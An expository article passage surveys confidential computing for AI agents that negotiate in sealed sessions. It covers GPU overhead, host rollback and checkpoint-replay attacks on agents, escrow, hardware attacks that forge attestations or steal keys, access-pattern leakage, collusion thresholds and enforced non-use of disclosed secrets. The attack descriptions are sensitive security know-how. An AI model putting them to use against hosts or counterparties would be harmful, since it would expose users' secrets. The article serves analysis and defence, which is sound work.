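The GPU calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from the encrypted link to the central processor. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the GPU took about 16 microseconds, compared with 3.5 without protection. In one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In another test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by turning off a feature that tries to overlap data transfers, which the encrypted link handles one at a time. All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's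 main figures come from single runs.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the older H200 the relative slowdown shrinks as inputs get longer, which suits negotiations that begin with long documents. For a single negotiation, even the worst of these slowdowns hardly matters. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model with 229 billion parameters generated about 177 tokens a second for one user on eight protected GPUs. At that rate, ten messages of 100 tokens each take about six seconds, compared with more than a day under homomorphic encryption.

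Preparation can take longer than the conversation. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected GPU took Yin and Wang 287 seconds with standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for the encrypted link. Duddu and He needed about a minute to hash models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models take longer. Signing the inputs and outputs added at most about 0.2% to the running time.

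The strongest open-weight models are also harder to check because they don't fit on one GPU. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even at four bits each, almost twice the memory of a B300. Yin and Wang found that when a session uses several B300s, the principals can attest the GPUs but not the host software that controls the network between them. For now, the principals must choose between a smaller model on fully attested hardware and a stronger one that requires some trust in the host.

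### When the host runs the bargain again

A host that cannot read a session can still stop it and restart it from an earlier point. Suppose the host is working with the seller. The program saves its encrypted state to disk after both sides have sent their secrets, and the agents then agree on a price of 110. The host restores the saved state, the seller gives its agent tougher instructions, and the agents bargain again. The buyer's agent has no memory of the first round, so the seller can repeat this until the price stops rising. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old state is still genuine. A limit on the number of questions also fails if restoring the state resets the count.

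*ACRFence* (2026) demonstrated the same weakness in ordinary agent software, which often saves checkpoints so that an agent can recover from a crash. Restored agents repeated irreversible actions, and single-use authorisation tokens became usable again. A buyer's agent authorised to sign one purchase could therefore sign two.

The simplest defence is to save nothing. IPTF's program has no permanent storage and generates new keys each time it starts. After a restart, it cannot read secrets that the buyer encrypted with the old keys. The buyer's computer would have to send them again, and it can refuse. The principals should also confirm that the attested settings prevent the host from copying the running session or moving it to another machine.

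Negotiations that last for days need saved state, so they also need a counter that can only go up, which lets the program detect an outdated state. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the usual method. Each time the program saves its state, it hashes the contents, combines the hash with the current value of a counter in the processor, and signs the result. When it loads a saved state, it compares the stored counter value with the current one. If the host supplies the fifth saved state after the program has saved an eighth, the values differ and the program stops.

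A counter belongs to one machine, so it gives no protection if the session moves to another machine where the count starts at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes carrying the old value across and ending the session if that value fails to load. A power cut can also leave the counter one step ahead of the last saved state, so that the program would reject every state it has. *ElephantAgent* (2026), which protects the stored memory of AI agents, records each pending update so that it can repair an interrupted one.

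A one-time program, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed in 2008, can run only once, even if its owner is offline. The seller builds a garbled circuit containing its limit of 100 and stores the keys for the buyer's input, two for each digit, in a small hardware device. For each digit, the device gives out one key and destroys the other. The buyer can enter 120 and learn "yes", but cannot then try 110, because some of the keys it needs no longer exist. Software alone can't provide this, since the buyer could copy it and run each copy once. The circuit has to be as large as the computation, so the method suits a price comparison but not a language model. For a larger task, a TEE can get a similar effect by raising a counter before it accepts any input and not running again.

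### Releasing payment and information together

The host also controls the network, so it can deliver the result to one side and block the other's copy. A seller that learned of the agreement at 110 could offer the goods to a rival buyer at 111 while the first buyer waited. The problem is worse when the result is itself valuable, because a buyer who received a secret formula could keep it while the host blocked the instruction to pay. As with MPC, further messages between the two sides cannot fully solve this.

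Escrow lets neither side go first. For the sale of information at a price of 110, it could work as follows:

1. The buyer deposits 110 with an escrow agent or in a program on a blockchain.
2. The session sends the buyer the information in encrypted form, with a signature showing that the agreed program encrypted it.
3. Once the buyer confirms receipt, the session releases the decryption key in the same transaction that pays the seller.
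4. If no key appears by a deadline, the deposit returns to the buyer.

The host can still block the third step, which leaves the buyer with only an unreadable file and the seller unpaid. The signature protects the buyer from paying for a key that opens a worthless file. An escrow agent that handles only the money and the key never learns the information.

On a blockchain, the deadline needs a generous margin. Others can read a transaction before it becomes final, so a buyer could see the key shortly before the deadline and still get its deposit back if the payment did not go through in time. IPTF says the deadline must allow more time than the blockchain takes to make transactions final, which is one to four hours on some networks and seven days on others.

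If no payment is involved, a public notice can serve the same purpose. Choudhuri and colleagues showed in 2017 that each side can keep the encrypted result in its own TEE, which decrypts it only after receiving proof that a release notice has appeared on a public ledger. Because the ledger is public, a notice that lets one side decrypt the result also lets the other do so.

IPTF tested joint release in a swap of digital dollars for digital bonds on two blockchain test networks. Each party locks its asset so that the other needs a secret to claim it. A program in a TEE collects both secrets, checks them against the blockchains and publishes them in a single transaction. The program never holds the assets, and if it publishes nothing by the deadline, each party gets its own asset back.

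This design still depends on the TEE. An attacker who took control of it could reveal only one party's secret, and the other party could then claim the first party's asset and recover its own. IPTF suggests making the TEE's operator post a bond that it would lose for doing this, but the prototype doesn't include one. IPTF considers the design practical for institutions that know each other and can enforce a contract.

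## Judging how far the hardware can be trusted

Every check in a sealed session depends on a signature made by a chip. Principals who accept that signature trust the chip maker to have designed the isolation correctly and written sound firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. They also trust that nobody has stolen a signing key or physically tampered with the machine.

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip, such as a cloud provider, from the company that secures it. Many of the failures that researchers found in 2025 and 2026 undo this separation by letting whoever runs the machine read or alter what the chip maker promised to protect.

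### Flaws that an update can fix

Some failures come from the software around the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside TEEs. Before launch, the auditors found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, and Meta, WhatsApp's owner, has since fixed them. The auditors warn that any input the attestation does not cover, or any missing check on data, can become a vulnerability.

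Other failures are in the processor. In November 2026, researchers published two attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). One of them, *SKYFALL*, uses a side channel to recover data that a protected machine has left in the processor. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered the machine to pause at a convenient moment, but they say a real attacker could use a known technique instead.

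XCA's *Mior* (2026) exploits a flaw in how a server sets up memory protection at start-up. The attack lets the host read and change a protected machine's memory, or make a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless program. The Hacker News reports that reading and writing the memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker must control the server's management software and start-up firmware, which a host already does. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

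AMD treats both Skyfall and Mior as flaws to fix. It listed updates dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Each operator then has to install the firmware. An attestation normally includes the firmware version, so the principals' software can refuse machines that lack the update.

Even the update mechanism can fail. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, in February 2025 Google found a weak hash in the check that AMD processors apply to new microcode, the chip's internal instructions. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP.

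### Attacks through the memory

Physical attacks are harder to fix because they exploit a compromise in the design of server chips. A processor stores most of its data in separate memory modules and relies on encryption to protect it there. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some safeguards.

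The encryption on these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. It also lacks freshness, meaning the processor cannot detect whether memory holds the latest data or an older version that also decrypts correctly.

Since autumn 2025, researchers have published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that someone must fit between the processor and a memory module. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand parts to break the attestation of SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says extracting the key took less than 45 minutes. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. WireTap and Battering RAM worked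 only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail then extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, and only observes the memory traffic. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) also attacked DDR5 systems, but their device interferes with the memory as well. TDX, which appears in the table, is Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

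| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from a fully trusted machine |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Power to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program protected by SEV-SNP |
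| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 | Forged TDX attestations and, in TDX's default mode, the contents of another customer's machine |

These costs are far below the $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite from earlier work, but they exclude labour and expertise. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating software, but may need physical access for only a few minutes. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install and everything afterwards happens in software.

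TEE.fail also affects sessions that run a language model on a GPU. Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model service with no TEE protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had never promised its memory encryption would stop an attacker with physical access. It says it will not issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws) and advises customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected (Intel, 2025). Intel did not change this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, and that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing chips.

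Intel recommended an optional setting on its newer processors, called cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, has since shown that this setting stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's machine, but the attacker can still start a malicious machine and give it a forged attestation.

### Why a forged attestation does more damage than a leaked session

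If an attacker reads one session in the running example, the buyer could lose the 20 at stake in that sale, and having its limit of 120 revealed may weaken its position in the next one. A stolen attestation key does far more damage because its holder can sign false attestations on any computer.

If the seller buys such a key, it can set up an ordinary computer that passes all the buyer's checks, and read the limit and documents the buyer sends. The seller can then skip the bargaining and return a signed price of 120, which the buyer accepts as the outcome of a fair negotiation. TEE.fail, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025), reports that an attacker could read a customer's data and return incorrect output while faking a successful attestation.

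The seller can do the same to every later buyer until the chip maker cancels the key. That may take a long time, because the machine it was stolen from keeps working normally. Once the theft becomes known, even an honest host can't use results signed with that key before the theft to show that its past sessions were genuine, unless somebody can prove when they were signed.

Mior and DDRop produce false attestations by making a genuine machine sign a false description of its own software. They don't extract a key, so the forgery works only on a machine that the attacker controls. A principal can avoid such forgeries by accepting only machines run by a host it has reason to trust, but it then loses much of the benefit of using a TEE.

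### What the host sees without breaking in

A host can learn something even from an uncompromised TEE. Suppose the buyer's agent needs an archive of 100,000 contracts, which is too large for protected memory and stays encrypted on the host's disk. When the seller's agent asks about late delivery, the buyer's agent fetches a few contracts. The host cannot read them, but it can see which ones were fetched. If the agent fetches the same ones whenever a deadline comes up, the host can guess what they are about.

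The host can log every disk access without attacking the TEE. In *Opal*, Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) call such access patterns nearly as revealing as the query's text, because the records a search retrieves resemble the query in meaning.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a cryptographic method that hides which record a program is accessing. In the type that Kaviani and colleagues use, the storage forms a tree, and each encrypted record lies somewhere on a path from the root to a randomly chosen leaf. To fetch a record, the TEE reads data from every level of the record's path, so the host cannot tell which record is being fetched. The TEE then assigns the record to a new random path, so two requests for the same record look like requests for two unrelated paths. Doubling the size of the archive adds only one level to the tree, so the work per fetch grows slowly.

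The number of fetches can also reveal something about the question, because a search that follows leads from one document to the next takes more steps for some questions than others. Opal, a system that stores the long-term memory of personal AI assistants, avoids this by making the same number of fetches for every question. It first chooses what to look for using a small index of people, sources and dates kept inside the TEE.

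Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on artificial personal data against a system that loads a user's whole memory into the TEE for each request. Opal handled 33 times as many requests at a nineteenth of the infrastructure cost. It answered a query in 2.27 seconds, about half the time the other system took, and retrieved information 13 percentage points more accurately than a search by meaning alone. Loading the whole memory is a particularly expensive way to hide access patterns, so these figures show that ORAM is affordable but not how much it adds to the cost of an unprotected service.

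Opal still lets the host see whether a request reads or adds data, how long the user's messages and the replies are, and when they occur. A negotiation therefore needs a fixed schedule as well as the padding described earlier. The security proof also assumes that nobody has broken into the TEE, so it doesn't cover side channels within the processor or any of the physical attacks described above. When the documents run to only a few hundred pages, a simpler solution is for the program to load all of them into protected memory before the agents start to talk, so that later fetches never reach the disk.

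### The case against relying on TEEs

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on a company's servers can make AI features compatible with private messaging in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They point out that end-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company cannot read its users' messages. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the user's device, but some features need too much computing power to run there, and companies offer TEEs as the solution for those.

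dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a similar criticism of Meta's system. It says that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as the company running the servers. The post recommends running any AI on the user's own computer.

Negotiators can follow this advice only in part. Each agent can read its principal's documents on the principal's own machine, but the two sides' secrets still have to be combined somewhere, and MPC can handle only small computations. The criticism applies fully when the other side, or a company with a stake in the deal, runs the shared machine. A host with no stake in the deal has less reason to cheat, though one of its employees could still sell what the agents said.

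### Known locations and several vendors

One defence is to accept only machines in known data centres. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail led TEE operators to adopt such checks. The researchers were especially concerned about blockchain networks that anyone can join with a valid attestation, because an attacker can run a machine at home. A stricter check accepts only listed processors, so a key stolen from any other processor is useless. Intel says that platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control.

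Location checks make a casual attack much harder, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician in a data centre could still install the device, a supplier could ship a modified memory module, or the authorities could compel access. Location checks also don't stop Skyfall or Mior, which the host can carry out without touching the memory modules. A principal that relies on location is again trusting the company that runs the machine.

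Using hardware from several vendors protects a secret better only if each machine holds just part of it. If the principals run the same session on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, they can compare the results and may detect a false one, but an attacker has two places to steal the secrets from. The two makers' chips also share weaknesses, since TEE.fail and DDRop affected both. Choosing independent operators therefore matters at least as much as choosing different chips.

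Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose in *NDAI* splitting a secret among TEEs run by different providers so that, for example, any three of five can reconstruct it but any two hold no information about it. This suits a price comparison, because the TEEs can compute on the shares using MPC and no machine holds a whole price limit. Running a language model on shares would be far too slow, so one TEE must reassemble the secret for the session, and splitting protects it only before and afterwards.

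### How valuable a secret can be

Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret can be before the providers would gain by colluding to steal it. Suppose k providers have to collude and would share the secret's value, V, equally. If caught, each pays a penalty C, which includes fines and lost business. If D is the probability of getting caught, each provider can expect to gain (1 − D) × V/k and to lose D × C. Collusion does not pay as long as:

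V ≤ k × D/(1 − D) × C

The difficulty is how to calculate D from p, the probability that any one provider's breach is detected. The paper's threshold is:

V ≤ k × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ × C

This threshold corresponds to D = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability of detecting at least one breach. But the inequality printed just before it uses D = pᵏ, the probability of detecting every breach. With three providers and p = 0.3, the first formula gives D = 0.657 and the second gives D = 0.027. The largest safe value is about 5.7C with the first and about 0.08C with the second, a difference of almost seventyfold.

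The threshold is right if a single discovery exposes the whole conspiracy, for instance because investigators then examine everyone else who held a share. The inequality is right if the providers escape punishment unless every breach comes to light. An appendix to the paper defines detection in the same way as the threshold, so the inequality is probably a mistake. It would also defeat the purpose of splitting the secret, because adding providers would lower the safe value:

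| Providers needed (k) | Chance of detecting each breach (p) | Safe value if one detection is enough | Safe value if all must be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.43C | 0.43C |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5.7C | 0.08C |
| 5 | 0.3 | 25C | 0.01C |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09C | 0.000003C |

The last row may be the most realistic for physical attacks. Even on the generous reading, three providers that each face a penalty of $10 million can safely hold a secret worth only about $900,000. An interposer that only observes memory traffic changes no data, so it may leave no trace the customer can find. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which somebody inspecting the server might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. In one demonstration, its developers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original state without changing the machine's attestation. If p is zero, the safe value is zero however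 many providers take part.

Stephenson and colleagues reach a much higher figure, about $1.03 billion, even with p at only 0.005. They assume that a conspiracy of three providers is easier to detect than three separate breaches, which raises D from about 1.5% to 4.4% and the safe value from 0.045C to 0.138C. They also set C at $7.5 billion per provider, assuming that a detected breach would wipe out all future profit from the provider's TEE business. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc. If C were $75 million, the safe value would be about $10 million.

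The calculation also assumes a single theft of one secret. If the providers could steal from many customers before anyone noticed, V should be the total value of everything they could steal. A thousand secrets worth $1 million each would then be as tempting as one worth $1 billion. The penalty also deters only those who would bear it, and a technician who installs a $159 device has no reason to care about the provider's future profits.

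## Letting a buyer inspect a secret and enforcing non-use

If two principals trust the hardware enough for the value at stake, one can sell the other an undisclosed invention in a sealed session. The buyer's agent studies the whole invention there, and the program erases everything the agent has learned if the sides fail to agree. This enforced non-use answers Arrow's disclosure paradox.

A non-disclosure agreement offers weaker protection because it helps only after the buyer has misused the information, and the inventor must then discover the misuse, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. Stephenson and colleagues cite Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), who studied 1,600 start-ups seeking funding and found that many investment relationships never form because founders fear imitation.

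### A model of the sale

Stephenson and colleagues represent an invention by its value to a buyer who develops it. This value is between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. Without a buyer, the seller can still earn a fraction α of that value. If the invention is worth 0.5 and α is 0.2, the seller can earn 0.10 alone.

Without protection, the buyer can use whatever the seller reveals without paying. For example, an invention might produce 0.5 if the buyer invests in it but only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 otherwise. If the seller reveals everything, it earns 0. If it reveals half, the buyer takes 0.25 and the seller earns 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 from the rest. Any disclosure reduces the seller's earnings, so it reveals nothing. The buyer won't invest in something it hasn't seen, so the invention produces only 0.10.

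In a sealed session, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either agent quits or time runs out, the program deletes the session, so the buyer can no longer refuse the deal and keep the invention for free.

The model assumes that the agents follow the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that here gives each side half of the gain from a deal. The deal produces 0.5 instead of 0.10, a gain of 0.40, so each side ends up 0.20 better off. The seller's share of the value is

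(1 + α)/2 = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6

and the price is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

| | Without protection | With a sealed session |
|---|---|---|
| Seller earns | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Buyer earns | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Stephenson and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price, as long as the invention is worth no more than the hardware can safely protect. The seller has no reason to hold anything back, because they receive 60% of the value of each part of the invention in the sale and only 20% outside it.

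Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which rules out fully efficient trade between parties with private price limits, does not apply here because the buyer's agent reads the invention and need not rely on the seller's claims about its value. But the model also assumes that both sides know α, which reflects how well the seller could do alone. If only the seller knows α, it can claim that α is 0.6, which would raise the price to 0.40, and the buyer's agent may find nothing in the documents to disprove the claim.

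### How the budget affects the price

Before the session, the buyer gives its agent a budget. In the main version of the model, the budget equals the invention's value, which the buyer does not know until its agent has seen the invention. An appendix instead sets the budget at 0.6, the price of the most valuable invention possible. Real inventions are not valued on a scale from 0 to 1, so a real buyer has to guess what the best possible invention would be worth.

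A low budget can also force the price down. When α is 0.2, no seller can earn more than 0.20 alone, so a buyer that limits its agent's budget to 0.20 can still buy from every seller that prefers a poor deal to none. The seller in the example gets 0.20 instead of 0.30, still twice what it could earn alone. The buyer's average gain over all inventions rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget can work as a commitment in this way. They suggest the seller could respond by revealing less, or the rules could let the seller inspect the budget first. The principals could also write the pricing formula into the program they both approve. A buyer with a budget of 0.20 would then be unable to buy any invention worth more than 0.33, so it would have good reason to bring a larger budget.

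### Agents that get the price wrong

Stephenson and colleagues then let the buyer's agent make mistakes. It aims for the correct price but misses by a random amount, up to a maximum error in either direction. The seller's agent refuses if the offer is too low, and the buyer overpays if it is too high, but never by more than the budget allows.

When the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer's average gain falls to zero at a maximum error of 0.4 without a budget cap and 0.6 with one. Without errors, the buyer gains an average of 0.20 per invention. In the deals that go through, the overpayment averages half the maximum error, so a maximum error of 0.4 uses up the whole 0.20. The cap helps by preventing the largest overpayments. With a cap of 0.6, the agent cannot overpay for an invention worth 1, because the correct price is already 0.6. It can still pay up to 0.6 for the invention worth 0.5, so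 the buyer can still lose money.

These thresholds show when the buyer stops gaining, but many deals fail well before that. Half of all errors are underpayments, and in this model the seller's agent refuses all of them, however small. It would turn down 0.29 for the invention in the example, although the seller can earn only 0.10 alone. Stephenson and colleagues say in their abstract that budget caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the efficiency gains, but in the version they work out in detail, exactly half of the deals fail and half of the gains are lost.

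If the errors are small, the buyer can fix this by offering slightly more than the correct price. For example, if the error never exceeds 0.05, adding 0.05 to every offer saves all the deals and raises the buyer's average gain from about 0.09 to 0.15. For errors of up to twice the seller's share, an appendix to the paper shows that a small extra payment helps the buyer only if the seller's share is below half, and in this model it is always above half.

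The model also assumes that the agent's errors average out to zero and don't depend on the invention. Stephenson and colleagues concede that agents may make larger errors on more complex inventions, which could reduce the gains substantially. They suggest correcting a known bias by telling the agent to pay less. This is harder when the agent overvalues only some inventions, because their sellers have the most reason to come forward. Suppose half of the inventions on offer are worth 0.5, the other half have a hidden flaw that makes them worthless, and the agent cannot tell them apart. The buyer then pays 0.30 for something worth 0.25 on average, and a cap of 0.6 does not prevent this. If the buyer lowers its price, sellers with sound inventions may leave first, since they can earn something on their own.

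### Whether an agent can judge what it sees

The model assumes that the buyer's agent knows an invention's value as soon as it sees it. This assumption is most realistic for inventions that a program can test during the session, such as an algorithm or a trading strategy that can be run on past prices. Many other inventions have to be tested in a laboratory or factory. Stephenson and colleagues open their paper with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine clock let sailors work out their longitude. An agent could have read Harrison's drawings, but showing that the clock kept time at sea took a voyage to Jamaica.

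Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) provide some early evidence on agents' judgment in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. They simulated a market, the Information Bazaar, in which agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with priced passages, which the buyer's agent could read in full before deciding what to buy. The simulator then erased every passage the buyer's agent had declined. Only the simulator enforced this erasure, so a real seller would have to trust whoever ran the market.

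One experiment with 30 questions compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only paper and section titles. Reading made GPT-4 and Llama 2 about 17 and 18 percentage points more likely to buy the right passage and nothing else, and GPT-3.5 about 5 points more likely. Llama 2 improved mostly because it stopped buying unnecessary passages along with the right one. The models also made basic mistakes. GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless the researchers had it argue both sides of the purchase first, and all three models favoured or avoided passages according to their position in the list.

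Today's models are far stronger, but the task was much easier than valuing an invention. Each question had a passage known to answer it, because a language model had written the question from that passage.

Even a perfect judge can misjudge a secret's value if the seller chooses what to show. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that fits the sale of a manufacturing process. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the process will work in a factory. The seller has a good laboratory result, which would raise this to 40%, and a report of a disappointing pilot run, which would then lower it to 20%. Under the paper's definition of value, a buyer who sees only the laboratory result rates the information at 0.31, and one who sees both rates it at 0.04. The seller can therefore charge about seven times as much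 by leaving out the pilot run.

Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent buy more information about the offer, such as a correction from a rival expert, before it decides. The agent must remember what it bought until its final decision. They illustrate this with an agent that learns that raw legumes are toxic and, separately, that boiling removes the toxin. If it forgets about the boiling before it chooses a meal, it settles for rice, which is less healthy. For an undisclosed invention, the outside expert's agent would also have to work inside the sealed session, and the program would have to erase both agents after a refusal. The principals could also require the seller to sign a statement that it has handed over all its test results, with a penalty if the statement proves false.

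### Proving selected facts instead

A seller could use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid showing the invention at all. This cryptographic method convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a chemist could prove that a secret simulation predicts a certain yield. Stephenson and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach.

A buyer may not know what to ask a seller to prove. In one example, the seller proves that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel. The buyer pays, expecting a forklift, and receives an elephant. The claims were true, but the buyer never thought to ask whether the product needed 40 gallons of water a day. If the buyer's agent could see that the product was an elephant, it would know what else to check.

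The other weakness is that the proven fact may itself be the secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. If it had announced only that it had achieved a controlled chain reaction, rival programmes would have learned which approaches to drop.

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and similar currencies. They did not want to give attackers the design, but Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that an unsupported estimate could also do harm by undermining public confidence. They therefore kept the central circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge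 proof that they had one of a stated size. The proof showed that the secret circuit had passed a program's check of its answers on 9,000 random inputs.

Experts had little trouble knowing what to ask here, because they already knew that the circuit's size and correctness mattered. But Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their framing of the statement they proved revealed two features of their method, including a known shortcut called windowed arithmetic. By June, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), others had matched and improved the hidden circuits. The announcement may have helped them by showing what was possible, but they might have succeeded anyway. Gidney, one of the researchers behind the proof, writes that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". These circuits share adders and multipliers with many others,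 so a published improvement to one tends to improve the rest.

The proof also depended on ordinary software. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited bugs in that software to produce a proof of a better circuit than Google's without any advance in quantum computing. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific results are still valid. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore has to check the software behind it, just as they would for a sealed session.

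Selective proof works well when the buyer can state in advance exactly what it needs, such as a faster algorithm or a smaller circuit, but full inspection is better when the buyer has to explore. With either method, a disclosed fact may give the secret away, because a seller usually has to say something about an invention to attract a buyer. A seller could combine the two by proving one carefully chosen fact to attract serious buyers and leaving the rest for the sealed session.

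### When facts cannot be separated

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) helps to show when proving selected facts is enough. It describes two countries close to war over a territory. Only Country B knows whether its army is strong. B could prove its strength to Country A by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that A could attack.

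Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A considers both equally likely. A's best offer is 0.2, just enough to satisfy a weak B. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it goes to war, and A can expect only 0.2. If B let the inspectors in, A would raise its offer to 0.6 but would also attack the weak point, leaving B worse off than in the war.

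Conditional revelation solves this. B admits the inspectors only if A has bound itself to offer a strong B 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. B then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and A keeps 0.3 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version, known as a folk theorem. If players can bind themselves in this way and cannot fake what they reveal, they can reach any feasible outcome, including any fully efficient one, that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others tried to punish it. The theorem does not predict which of these outcomes they will choose, and it doesn't help with price limits, which nobody can verify.

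If the inspectors could confirm the army's strength without seeing the weak point, conditional revelation would be unnecessary in this example. A strong country would prove its strength, and A would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Similarly, the seller of an invention can openly prove the facts that matter to the buyer if it can separate them from the secret. Otherwise, it needs a guarantee about how the buyer will use what it sees.

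If each side will reveal its secret only after the other does, both could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs avoid this by simulating each other. Each has a small chance of revealing unconditionally so that the simulation ends, which makes the programs slightly exploitable. A sealed session also avoids the wait, because one agreed program holds both secrets and checks the conditions.

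### Forgetting as a move in the game

Enforced non-use can also change how the parties behave before anyone forgets anything. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories. When a player takes it in view of the others, they know what the player can no longer act on and adjust their behaviour. For an AI agent, a TEE could play the role of the pill.

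In one example, a spy sells a list of names, and the buyer pays before inspecting it. A buyer that rejects the list gets its money back only after taking the pill. The buyer can also demand that the seller take the pill after a sale, so that the seller cannot sell the names to someone else. An AI seller could offer a similar promise of exclusivity by deleting its own copy, though its principal would have to show that no other copy exists.

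In another example, which Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sees the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at the same amount both times. Only the customer knows this amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A shopkeeper who remembers who bought on the first day will raise the price for those customers on the second. Customers expect this, so many of them wait. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day. A customer who buys then faces a price of 0.6 on the second day, while one who waits can still buy at 0.3. Only customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, and a customer who values it at exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 either way.

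These customers make up 40% of the total and pay 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 over the two days. Another 30%, who value the item at between 0.3 and 0.6, buy only on the second day and pay 0.3. The shopkeeper's average revenue is therefore

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

Schlegel and Sun state this total correctly, but the sum they print swaps the weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and would give 0.39.

A shopkeeper who is certain to forget treats the customer as new each day and charges 0.5 both times. Half of all customers buy on both days, so the average revenue is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. Forgetting earns the shopkeeper more because customers no longer have a reason to hide how much they would pay.

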